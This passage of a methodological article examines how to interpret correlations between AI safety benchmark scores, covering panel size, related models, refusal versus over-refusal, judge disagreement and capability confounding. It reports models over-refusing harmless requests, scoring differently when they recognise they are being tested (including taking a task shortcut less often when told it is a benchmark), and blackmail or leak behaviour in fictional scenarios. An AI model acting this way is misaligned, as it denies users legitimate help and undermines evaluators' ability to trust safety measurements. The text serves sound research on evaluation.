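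That makes 54 correlations on the same 11 models, of which we would expect about three to pass by chance. Fifteen pass, so the table is not just noise. But 11 of the 15 involve size, capability or a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Only four of the 36 correlations for the other six benchmarks pass, with strengths between 0.61 and 0.65, just above the 0.60 threshold for 11 models. We would expect about two to pass by chance, so it would be unwise to rely on any of the four. A Bonferroni correction for 54 tests would raise the threshold to about 0.85, and only three correlations reach that, all from the general advice setting.

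### Related models count for less

All these formulas assume that each model is an independent data point, but the second and third models from a family add less information than the first. Linguists have the same problem with related languages, and *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it by estimating separate correlations for language families and for the languages within them.

The loss depends on how alike relatives are on each score. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of the variation between models that lies between families. An ICC of 0 means that relatives are no more alike than strangers, and an ICC of 1 means that they have identical scores. For n models in families of equal size m, the effective number of independent models is approximately

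n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC_x × ICC_y),

where x and y are the two scores.

The formula comes from how much r varies by chance when the two scores are unrelated. The variance of r is then about 1/n² times a sum over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself. Each pair adds the product of its similarity on x and its similarity on y, which is 1 for a model paired with itself, ICC_x × ICC_y for two relatives, and 0 for two unrelated models. Each model has m − 1 relatives, so the sum is n(1 + (m − 1) × ICC_x × ICC_y). Dividing by n² gives the variance, and n_eff is the number of independent models that would have the same variance. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* applies the same reasoning to measurements over time, where neighbouring moments take the place of relatives.

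If 21 models come from seven families of three and both ICCs are 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28, so the panel counts as about nine independent models. The correlation needed for significance rises from 0.43 to about 0.67. If both ICCs were 1, the panel would count as seven models, one per family. It would still count as 21 if either ICC were 0, because similarity within families creates spurious correlations only when it affects both scores.

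Real ICCs for safety scores are probably well above zero. Wang and colleagues adjusted two safety scores for capability, then estimated how much of the remaining variation was between developers, using seven developers with at least three models each. After a correction for small groups, the estimates were 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If we treat these estimates as ICCs, correlating the two scores across the 33 models in that comparison is about as informative as correlating them across 19 independent models.

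### Leaving out models and developers

A simple way to see how much a correlation depends on particular models is a leave-one-out check, which means dropping each model in turn and recomputing the correlation. When several models come from one developer, it makes more sense to drop all of that developer's models together, since removing one of three similar models changes little.

Wang and colleagues recalculated their near-zero correlation across 18 models, leaving out each developer's models in turn, and it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Their published scores show that the correlation is lowest without OpenAI's six models and highest without Meta's three. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the safest AgentHarm score in the panel (0.89) but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records, and Llama-3.1-70B was similar (0.78 and 11%). They conclude that neither the early negative correlation nor the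 later near-zero one is stable.

Eshuijs and colleagues report leave-one-out ranges for their 11 models. In the table below, positive correlations mean that models with a higher value on the characteristic were safer after training, which reverses the signs in the original:

| Setting | Characteristic | All 11 models | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Size | +0.84 | +0.82 to +0.94 |
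| General advice | Size | −0.81 | −0.82 to −0.60 |
| Politics | Size | −0.72 | −0.56 to −0.12 |
| Therapy | Low sycophancy | −0.31 | −0.60 to −0.20 |
| General advice | Low sycophancy | +0.87 | +0.86 to +0.94 |
| Politics | Low sycophancy | +0.57 | −0.44 to +0.03 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and less safe in the general advice setting, and no single model is responsible for either result. The figures for politics are harder to accept, because leave-one-out values should scatter around the value for the full panel, and both ranges exclude it. For sycophancy, the full panel gives +0.57 and no panel of ten gives more than +0.03. A difference in how the two columns were calculated, or an error in one of them, is a more likely explanation than the one Eshuijs and colleagues give, which is that removing one model can erase the correlation.

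Their study also reports confidence intervals from a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. They had trained each model three times, and each new dataset used one of the three runs for every model. The interval for size in the therapy setting (+0.57 to +0.84 with the sign reversed) therefore shows how much the correlation would vary if someone trained the same 11 models again, not how much it would vary with 11 different models. Fisher's formula estimates the variation with different models and gives +0.48 to +0.96, but even this calculation treats five versions of Qwen1.5 as independent.

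To account for how the result might change with a different set of models, a researcher has to resample models, as *Is Capability a Liability?* does for its panels of 26 to 29. To account for related models as well, the researcher resamples developers. With eight developers, each new dataset is made by drawing a developer at random eight times and including all of that developer's models each time. Some developers therefore appear more than once and others not at all.

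One of Wang and colleagues' correlations remains distinguishable from zero under this treatment. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance had a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models, and resampling the eight developers gave an interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Fisher's formula, adapted for the adjustment, would give a narrower interval of about +0.38 to +0.89. A positive correlation is expected, since both tests measure harmful compliance. But the resampling interval would include zero if two models without valid AgentHarm results turned out to be very safe on that test. The interval is also only approximate, because eight developers are few for this method.

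Checks like these are more convincing when researchers decide in advance what would count as passing. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compares 12 models' rankings on a benchmark about changes to companies with their rankings on real cases of such changes. Its test plan, fixed before the benchmark runs, required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, a bootstrap interval above zero, and a correlation of at least 0.4 after the removal of any one model. Twelve models were enough because the agreement was so strong: the correlation was 0.92, the interval's lower bound was 0.50, and the lowest correlation after removing a model was 0.90.

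### From 21 models to 40

Wang and colleagues also looked for a tradeoff between capability and safety. Their capability score combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their safety score measured how often a model avoided blackmailing someone or leaking secrets across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The correlation across 21 models was −0.44, which suggests that more capable models behave less safely.

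Whether that result is significant depends on the method. Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.73 to −0.01, which just excludes zero, but resampling the models gives −0.85 to +0.09, which includes it.

Wang and colleagues then added models in two batches. The six models in the first batch had a correlation of +0.54 among themselves. Before testing the second batch, they predicted that the correlation across all models would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation was +0.01 among the 13 models in the second batch and −0.16 across all 40 models. The overall correlation was within the predicted range, but its interval (−0.54 to +0.22) still included −0.44.

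The tension may not have faded as newer models came out. The estimated change in the correlation was +0.27, with an interval of −0.25 to +0.78, which includes no change. A change is harder to estimate than a single correlation because both correlations being compared are uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that a different mix of developers could not by itself explain the estimated change. When they drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel with the original mix of developers, the median correlation was −0.17.

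They also calculated the correlation between capability and safety within each developer that had at least four models:

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

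None of the 12 correlations is significant, though some are large, and the weighted averages are close to zero (−0.14 and +0.26). The correlations therefore can't show that capability makes models safer at Anthropic and OpenAI and more dangerous elsewhere, even though their signs fit that pattern. Mistral's −1.00 is based on only four models, and four models would produce a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, by chance one time in 12. The signs within groups matter for Simpson's paradox, but these groups are too small to establish them.

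Wang and colleagues treat their whole analysis as exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing the results of the last. They ran each model once per benchmark, and the models' scores on the two fictional scenarios agreed only moderately. Their capability score covers knowledge and reasoning but not tool use. They also say that their comparisons between developers are not causal.

### Finding no correlation

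The same uncertainty applies when a study finds nothing. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether safety training makes models withhold medical information from people who need it. It includes 22 pairs of prompts that present much the same case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Each answer is scored for the harm done by what it leaves out, and the difference between the two scores shows how much more a model withholds from the patient.

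Before collecting the main data, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they appeared to have had, and registered the prediction that this gap would grow with safety training. A tradeoff would therefore show up as a positive correlation, because here a larger gap is worse. After a planned exclusion, five models remained:

| Model, from least to most safety training | Gap |
|---|---|
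| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 |

The rank correlation was +0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475. Registering the prediction ruled out a search through many pairs, but five models are too few to show much. Only five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a weaker correlation could not have reached significance. Dropping Claude Opus 4.6 changes the correlation to −0.80, while dropping Llama or DeepSeek raises it to +0.40. The gap for Opus is also in doubt, because Opus graded these answers, including its own. An independent judge put the gap at 0.06.

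Gringras also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every correlation large enough to matter, rather than whether they rule out a correlation of zero. Gringras set the threshold at 0.3 in either direction. The 90% interval ran from −0.79 to +0.85, so the data were compatible with a large correlation in either direction as well as with none. The study found no support for the prediction, but also no evidence that safety training and withholding are unrelated.

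Other researchers have also been careful about what they conclude from small panels. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 among six models, with an interval of about −0.85 to +0.70, and calls it "inconclusive, not evidence against" the effect it was looking for. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) compared capability with resistance to repeated attacks in ten models and concluded that they could not tell from their data even whether the relationship was positive or negative.

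The near-zero correlation that Hasan and Biswas found between over-refusal and harmful compliance should be read with the same caution. For r = −0.032 and 21 independent models, the 95% confidence interval from Fisher's method is −0.46 to +0.41. If similarities within model families made the 21 equivalent to only nine independent models, the interval would be −0.68 to +0.65. The true correlation could therefore be moderately strong in either direction.

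Showing that a correlation is negligible takes more data than detecting a moderate one. A study needs at least 32 independent models for a 90% interval to fall entirely between −0.3 and +0.3, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. It needs about 92 to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval when the true correlation is zero.

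## Whether two scores measure two properties: the case of refusals

Adding models makes a correlation more precise, but it can't show what the two scores measure. Refusals are a good test case because three studies got different answers to nearly the same question, which is whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. If they do, the correlation is negative when both scores are set so that higher is better.

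| | Cui and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 32 from 8 families | 134 | 21, all open-weight |
| Good score on harmful requests | Refusing them | Refusing them | Producing no unsafe output |
| Good score on harmless requests | Not refusing them | Not refusing them | Not refusing them |
| Judge | GPT-4 | A language model for each benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B |
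| Correlation | −0.89 | −0.67 and −0.77 | −0.03 |

### How the studies scored refusals

Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse are rare in ordinary use, so Cui and colleagues created them by rewriting harmful ones. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then five milder versions of each prompt. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe, and about 80,000 passed. The benchmark also has about 600 toxic prompts. The correlation of −0.89 was calculated from results on the toxic prompts and OR-Bench-Hard, a selection of about 1,000 difficult harmless prompts. Claude-3-opus refused 98% of the toxic prompts and 91% of the hard harmless ones, while Mistral-large refused 73% and 10%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception to the pattern, refusing 96.5% of the toxic prompts but 13% of the hard harmless ones.

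Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested chat models with one billion to about a trillion parameters, including proprietary ones. They correlated scores on OR-Bench-Hard separately with scores on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The first study also used OR-Bench-Hard, so the results are not fully independent, but the harmful requests and most of the models are different. With 134 models, chance is not a plausible explanation, even if similarities within model families reduce the effective number to 30.

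Hasan and Biswas also used OR-Bench, but their confidence intervals are consistent with using the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both scores, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe output on 0.2% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, did badly on both (41% and 12%).

### Why one study found no correlation

Part of the answer is that Hasan and Biswas count only unsafe output as a failure on toxic prompts, so a model can do well without refusing, for example by correcting a prompt's premise.

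A single model also matters a great deal. If we recalculate the correlation from their published scores without Airavata, it changes from −0.03 to −0.40. Spearman's coefficient, which limits the influence of extreme scores, is −0.31 with Airavata included. Neither figure is significant with about 20 models, but neither supports the study's conclusion that the two failures are "effectively orthogonal". (The published table has 22 models. The reported correlation matches the 21 that remain without Llama-3.3-70B, which was also the judge.)

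Many scores in this panel are close to zero. Eight of the 21 models refuse fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts, and ten give unsafe output on fewer than 1% of the toxic ones. When scores are this close together, small errors can change the models' order. The prompts may also have been too easy to expose a tradeoff in the best models. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts here, but 69% of the hard harmless prompts in the OR-Bench study.

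Five models appear in both studies, which allows a more direct comparison. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better:

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused, Cui and colleagues (%) | Toxic prompts answered, Cui and colleagues (%) | Harmless prompts refused, Hasan and Biswas (%) | Unsafe output on toxic prompts, Hasan and Biswas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
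| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.3 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 39.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

The levels are very different, but the pattern is similar, with a rank correlation of −0.90 in the first study and −0.67 in the second. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, but these results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the other models in each panel. The OR-Bench panel contains several very strict models, such as Claude-2.1, which refused every toxic prompt and 99.8% of the hard harmless ones. The other panel has no model that strict, and it includes several small models that do poorly on both scores.

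The correlation also depends on the choice of prompts. Hasan and Biswas ran the same models on XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. Their published scores give a correlation of −0.31 on XSTest and +0.72 on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen correlation drops to +0.15 without Airavata and Jais-7B, so it isn't strong evidence against a tradeoff.

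### Whether the selection of hard prompts created the OR-Bench result

OR-Bench-Hard contains only prompts that at least three of a group of large models had refused. The group included Claude-3-opus, Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo-0125. Cui and colleagues then scored these same models on the hard set, which inflates the refusal rates of the stricter ones because their own refusals helped select the prompts. Claude-3-opus refused 9% of the full harmless set and 91% of the hard set. An early version of GPT-3.5-turbo that was not in the group refused 35% and 57%. This version looks nearly four times as overcautious as Claude-3-opus on the full set, but less overcautious than Claude-3-opus on the hard set.

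This selection strengthened the correlation a little but did not create it. Of the 32 models, 20 also have scores on the full set. Across these 20, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and the score on harmless prompts is −0.96 for the hard prompts and −0.88 for the full set.

Selecting prompts that models refuse could also collect harmful prompts that the vote had wrongly passed. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of passed prompts are actually toxic, assuming 10% were toxic before the vote. Suppose the selection kept 80% of these and 5% of the safe ones (both figures are invented). Toxic prompts would make up 23% of the hard set, and a model that correctly refused them would be penalized for over-refusal. The two scores would be negatively correlated partly because both prompt sets contained harmful requests. The correlation of −0.88 on the full set, where such errors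 should be rare, suggests that wrongly passed prompts are not the main explanation.

A rank correlation also doesn't show how much safety the extra refusals add. Fifteen of the 32 models refuse at least 95% of the toxic prompts, but their refusal rates on the hard harmless prompts range from 13% to almost 100%. Llama-2-70B refuses 3 percentage points more of the toxic prompts than GPT-4-turbo, and 83 points more of the harmless ones.

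### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every test item alike, although some items separate models much better than others. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, estimates how informative each item is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the two-parameter version, in which the probability that a model gives the response the benchmark rewards is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

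Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of passing is 50%. Discrimination determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. For example, two models with θ = −1 and θ = +1 would pass an item with b = 0 and a = 1 27% and 73% of the time, respectively. They would pass an item with the same difficulty but a = 3 5% and 95% of the time, so the second item distinguishes the two models much better.

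The fitting procedure estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. With thousands of items and fewer than 200 models, some estimates of a can come out far too large by chance, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add a penalty for extreme values. They fit each benchmark separately, which gives every model eight ability estimates, one per benchmark.

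"Ability" is misleading here because it means a tendency to refuse on HarmBench but a tendency not to refuse on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refused everything would have very high ability on HarmBench and very low ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

### Factor analysis

Eight abilities give 28 correlations. Factor analysis tests whether a few hidden traits, called factors, could account for most of these correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly the factor affects it. With a single factor, the loading is the benchmark's correlation with the factor, and the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

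For example, suppose that HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had loadings of 0.95, 0.94 and −0.76 on one factor. The predicted correlations would be:

- HarmBench and SORRY-Bench: 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89
- HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard: 0.95 × −0.76 = −0.72
- SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard: 0.94 × −0.76 = −0.71

The observed correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is 0.89, and the other two correlations are −0.67 and −0.77, so one trait accounts for these three benchmarks quite well.

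It does much worse with all eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explains 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. They chose three because two left too large a gap between predicted and observed correlations. Some of their other checks supported two, and they consider it well established only that there are at least two. They then rotated the factors, re-expressing the same solution so that each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, and allowed the factors to correlate.

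They named the three factors after the benchmarks that load on them:

- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests in unusual literary styles) at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard at the other.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm: AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a test of how models handle sensitive health questions.

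Strictness and truthfulness correlate at 0.01, so stricter models are neither more nor less truthful on these measures. Strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the factor names call for some caution. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but groups with TruthfulQA, so we can't tell what a benchmark's scores reflect from its content alone. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score answers by searching for set phrases. Their shared factor may partly reflect this scoring method, which would give models credit for using certain words.

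Individual benchmarks can also suggest tradeoffs that don't appear between the factors. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. A study with only these two tests might report that making models safer makes them less truthful, even though strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated across the wider set. At least one of the tests must be measuring something besides its main factor.

### A tradeoff, or one trait scored twice

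HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard load on the same factor with opposite signs. On one reading, both measure how readily a model refuses, since refusals improve its score on HarmBench and worsen it on OR-Bench-Hard. A negative correlation would then show only that models differ in how readily they refuse, which we could have learned from either test alone.

The sign given to a benchmark's scores affects how the evidence looks. As published, the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, which a reader might take as a conflict between safety properties. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reverse OR-Bench-Hard so that it too rewards refusing, the average becomes +0.78, and a reader would probably conclude that all three benchmarks test the same thing.

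On the other reading, the two tests contain different requests, and a model that recognises harm well enough can pass both. GPT-4-turbo comes fairly close. The strong correlation then suggests that models differ more in their refusal thresholds than in how well they recognise harm. The two kinds of error also harm different people, whatever factor analysis finds. Refusing to answer a question about medication harms the person who asked, while helping to plan a fraud harms its victim.

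The size of the correlations favours a mixture of the two readings. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test much the same behaviour, share about 79% of their variation (0.89 squared), while each shares only 45% to 59% with OR-Bench-Hard. The rest probably isn't mostly noise, since OR-Bench-Hard has over 1,300 items. Models therefore differ in more than strictness, and the two scores overlap only partly.

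Changing the instructions given to individual models provides some further evidence. Cui and colleagues told four models to be safe as well as helpful by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. For GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on hard harmless ones. For Mistral-large, they rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and 10 on hard harmless ones.

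In the threshold model, GPT-3.5-turbo became stricter but no better at telling the two sets apart, since its d′ stayed at about 1.4. Mistral-large's d′ rose from roughly 1.9 to 2.3. The same instruction thus had a much larger downside in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Mistral-large. These changes are better evidence of a tradeoff than the correlation of −0.89, but only of a tradeoff under that instruction.

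### Scores that must add up to one

Some negative correlations follow from arithmetic. If a judge sorts every response to a set of prompts into refusal, safe answer or unsafe answer, the three shares add up to 100% for each model, so when one share rises, the other two combined must fall. If the three shares have the same variance across models, the average correlation between them is −0.5.

Suppose three shares each have variance v, and let c be the average covariance between two of them. The shares always total 100%, so the variance of their total, 3v + 6c, is zero. Therefore c = −v/2, and the average correlation is −0.5. With two categories, the correlation is always −1.

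Hasan and Biswas use these three categories, but their two failure rates come from different prompts, so they don't have to sum to a fixed total. The problem would arise if someone correlated the refusal rate with the rate of safe answers on the same prompts and took the result as evidence that caution reduces helpfulness.

### Noisy scores and disagreeing judges

Random error in the scores usually hides tradeoffs. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not measurement error. If the errors in two scores are independent, they leave the covariance unchanged but spread the scores out more, so that

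observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

When two scores each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of −0.6 shrinks to −0.6 × 0.7 = −0.42. Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation. With 21 models, a correlation of −0.42 is slightly too weak to be statistically significant.

Judges are one source of such error. Hasan and Biswas had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B judge the same responses. The over-refusal rates they measured with the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Most disagreements were about answers with disclaimers or indirect help, where it is unclear what should count as harmful.

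If we treat these two correlations as rough reliabilities, a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as about −0.36. That is much weaker, but this effect can't reduce a strong tradeoff to the reported −0.03. Airavata is a better explanation for that result.

The study also compared the judges with a human on 50 responses where the judges had disagreed. The human agreed with Llama on 47 and with Qwen on 41. If the judges gave different labels, the human can't have agreed with both, so the two counts should add up to no more than 50, not 88. Either some of the 50 were not real disagreements or the figures contain an error, so the check is weak evidence about which judge is better.

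Errors that affect both scores in the same way can create a correlation. Suppose a judge counts any answer with a long warning as a refusal. Models that add long warnings to every answer would appear to refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, even if they answered them all. A second judge that made the same error would reproduce the correlation.

### Ceilings

We can't learn much from a benchmark about how its property relates to others when most models get nearly full marks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of human-written adversarial conversations. A plot of these scores against over-refusal would be nearly flat, regardless of how the models would respond to harder requests.

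Item response theory recovers some of the lost differences by giving more weight to the few items that safe models fail. Spagliardi and colleagues found that models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart in estimated ability. On a test of 1,000 items, though, those scores would mean 43 failures and one failure. A single changed verdict could change the top model's estimated ability a lot, so these estimates are much less certain than the gap suggests.

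### Inability that counts as safety

A model can also score well on a safety test because it tries to do harm and fails. Suppose two models each attempt half of a set of harmful tasks and refuse the rest. The stronger model completes 90% of the tasks it attempts and the weaker one 20%. If the benchmark counts only completed tasks as failures, the stronger model scores 55% on safety and the weaker one 90%, although they refuse equally often. AgentHarm can have this problem because it scores task completion.

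WMDP-Bio is a more extreme case. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, and Spagliardi and colleagues score a correct answer as unsafe. A model that learns more biology will therefore tend to score as less safe, even if it never helps anyone with a weapon. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to estimate what a model could contribute to an attack. But a negative correlation between WMDP-Bio safety and general knowledge would mostly show that both tests measure knowledge.

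OR-Bench avoids this problem because its judge is instructed to count any direct attempt to respond as an answer, regardless of accuracy. But this means a useless reply to a harmful request counts the same as a dangerous one. Hasan and Biswas's judge checks for harmful content instead, so it may rate a clumsy attempt at harm as safe. This is another reason the two studies can reach different results for the same model.

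### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which can affect many scores at once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, gives some idea of how common this is. Its main figure, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), is that the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the system card doesn't make clear whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

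A small experiment shows that the effect can differ sharply between closely related models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. How often models recognise tests also depends on the developer and date. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

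The evidence suggests that recognizing a test does not always improve a model's safety score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation moved them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

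This matters for refusals because OR-Bench's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones by design. A model that identified both tests correctly could refuse on HarmBench and answer on OR-Bench-Hard, improving both scores. If enough models did this to varying degrees, a negative correlation would weaken or even reverse. A model that mistook OR-Bench-Hard for a test of harmful requests might refuse more on both, which would strengthen the negative correlation.

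None of the three refusal studies reports how often its models recognised the tests, but one experiment suggests how much recognition could affect scores. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69. An increase of that size would raise a model's pass rate from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. The models were following an explicit instruction, so the effect of recognising a test unprompted may well be smaller.

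## Capability, compute and release date as common causes

Two accurate scores for two separate properties can still correlate because of a confounder, and among language models the main suspect is general capability. In a causal diagram, an arrow means that changing one thing would change the other:

property X ← capability → property Y

No arrow joins X and Y, so retraining a model to improve X without changing its capability would leave Y where it was. The two scores correlate all the same. Suppose that capability has a correlation of +0.7 with X and −0.6 with Y, and put all three on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each model's X is then 0.7 times its capability plus some influences of its own, and its Y is −0.6 times its capability plus other influences. If we multiply X by Y and average over many models, the unrelated influences cancel out, which leaves

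0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.42.

With 23 models, a correlation of that size is already significant, even though neither property affects the other.

A partial correlation estimates what remains once capability is out of the picture. We predict X from capability, predict Y from capability, and correlate the two sets of prediction errors. On the standardised scale the errors are X − r_XC × C and Y − r_YC × C, where C is capability. Their covariance is r_XY − r_XC × r_YC and their variances are 1 − r_XC² and 1 − r_YC², so

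partial correlation = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²)).

In the example, the numerator is −0.42 + 0.42 = 0, and the apparent tradeoff disappears.

A common cause can also hide a negative relationship between two properties. Suppose capability correlates +0.7 with both properties, and the raw correlation between them is +0.2. The formula gives (0.2 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = −0.57, so among equally capable models, those that do better on one property tend to do clearly worse on the other. Capability has the same effect here as resources did in the bird example. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the −0.57 would be about −0.81 to −0.16, which is wide but excludes zero.

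### How *Safetywashing* measures capability

Adjusting for capability requires a numerical measure of it, and the standard one comes from *Safetywashing*. Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks improve simply because models get more capable, since a company could present those gains as progress on safety.

They ran their models on twelve capability tests, including MMLU, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the results of each test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varies most across models, and used this sum as each model's capability score. Tests whose results rise and fall together get more weight than tests whose results vary independently. For the chat models, the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in all twelve tests. Scores ranged from −7.6 for Qwen-1.5-0.5B to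 +4.9 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The capability score is nearly interchangeable with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ren and colleagues estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Among base models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the capability score.

To decide what counts as a high correlation, they looked at tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and their own capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They called anything below 0.40 low. By coincidence, 0.39 is roughly what 26 models need for significance. These are some of their results for the 26 chat models, with higher scores always safer:

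| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreak text | −0.28 |
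| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP-Bio | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

The 0.40 threshold applies only to positive correlations, so sycophancy counts as "low" at −0.67. That makes sense for their purpose, because nobody can pass off a capability gain as safety progress on a test where capable models do worse. For tradeoffs, the bottom rows matter as much as the top ones. If capability were the only link between ETHICS and the sycophancy test, the two would still correlate at about 0.82 × (−0.67) = −0.55. Someone who plotted one against the other might well conclude that teaching a model ethics makes it a flatterer. (The multiplication is exact for Pearson's r under these assumptions,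 and approximate for rank correlations like these.)

The formula for a safety metric can make its score depend on capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10 (lower is better). This happens because the score adds a penalty for miscalibration to a penalty for uncertain outcomes, and the second penalty shrinks as accuracy rises. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration when they used the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured miscalibration alone.

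### Which models belong in the same panel

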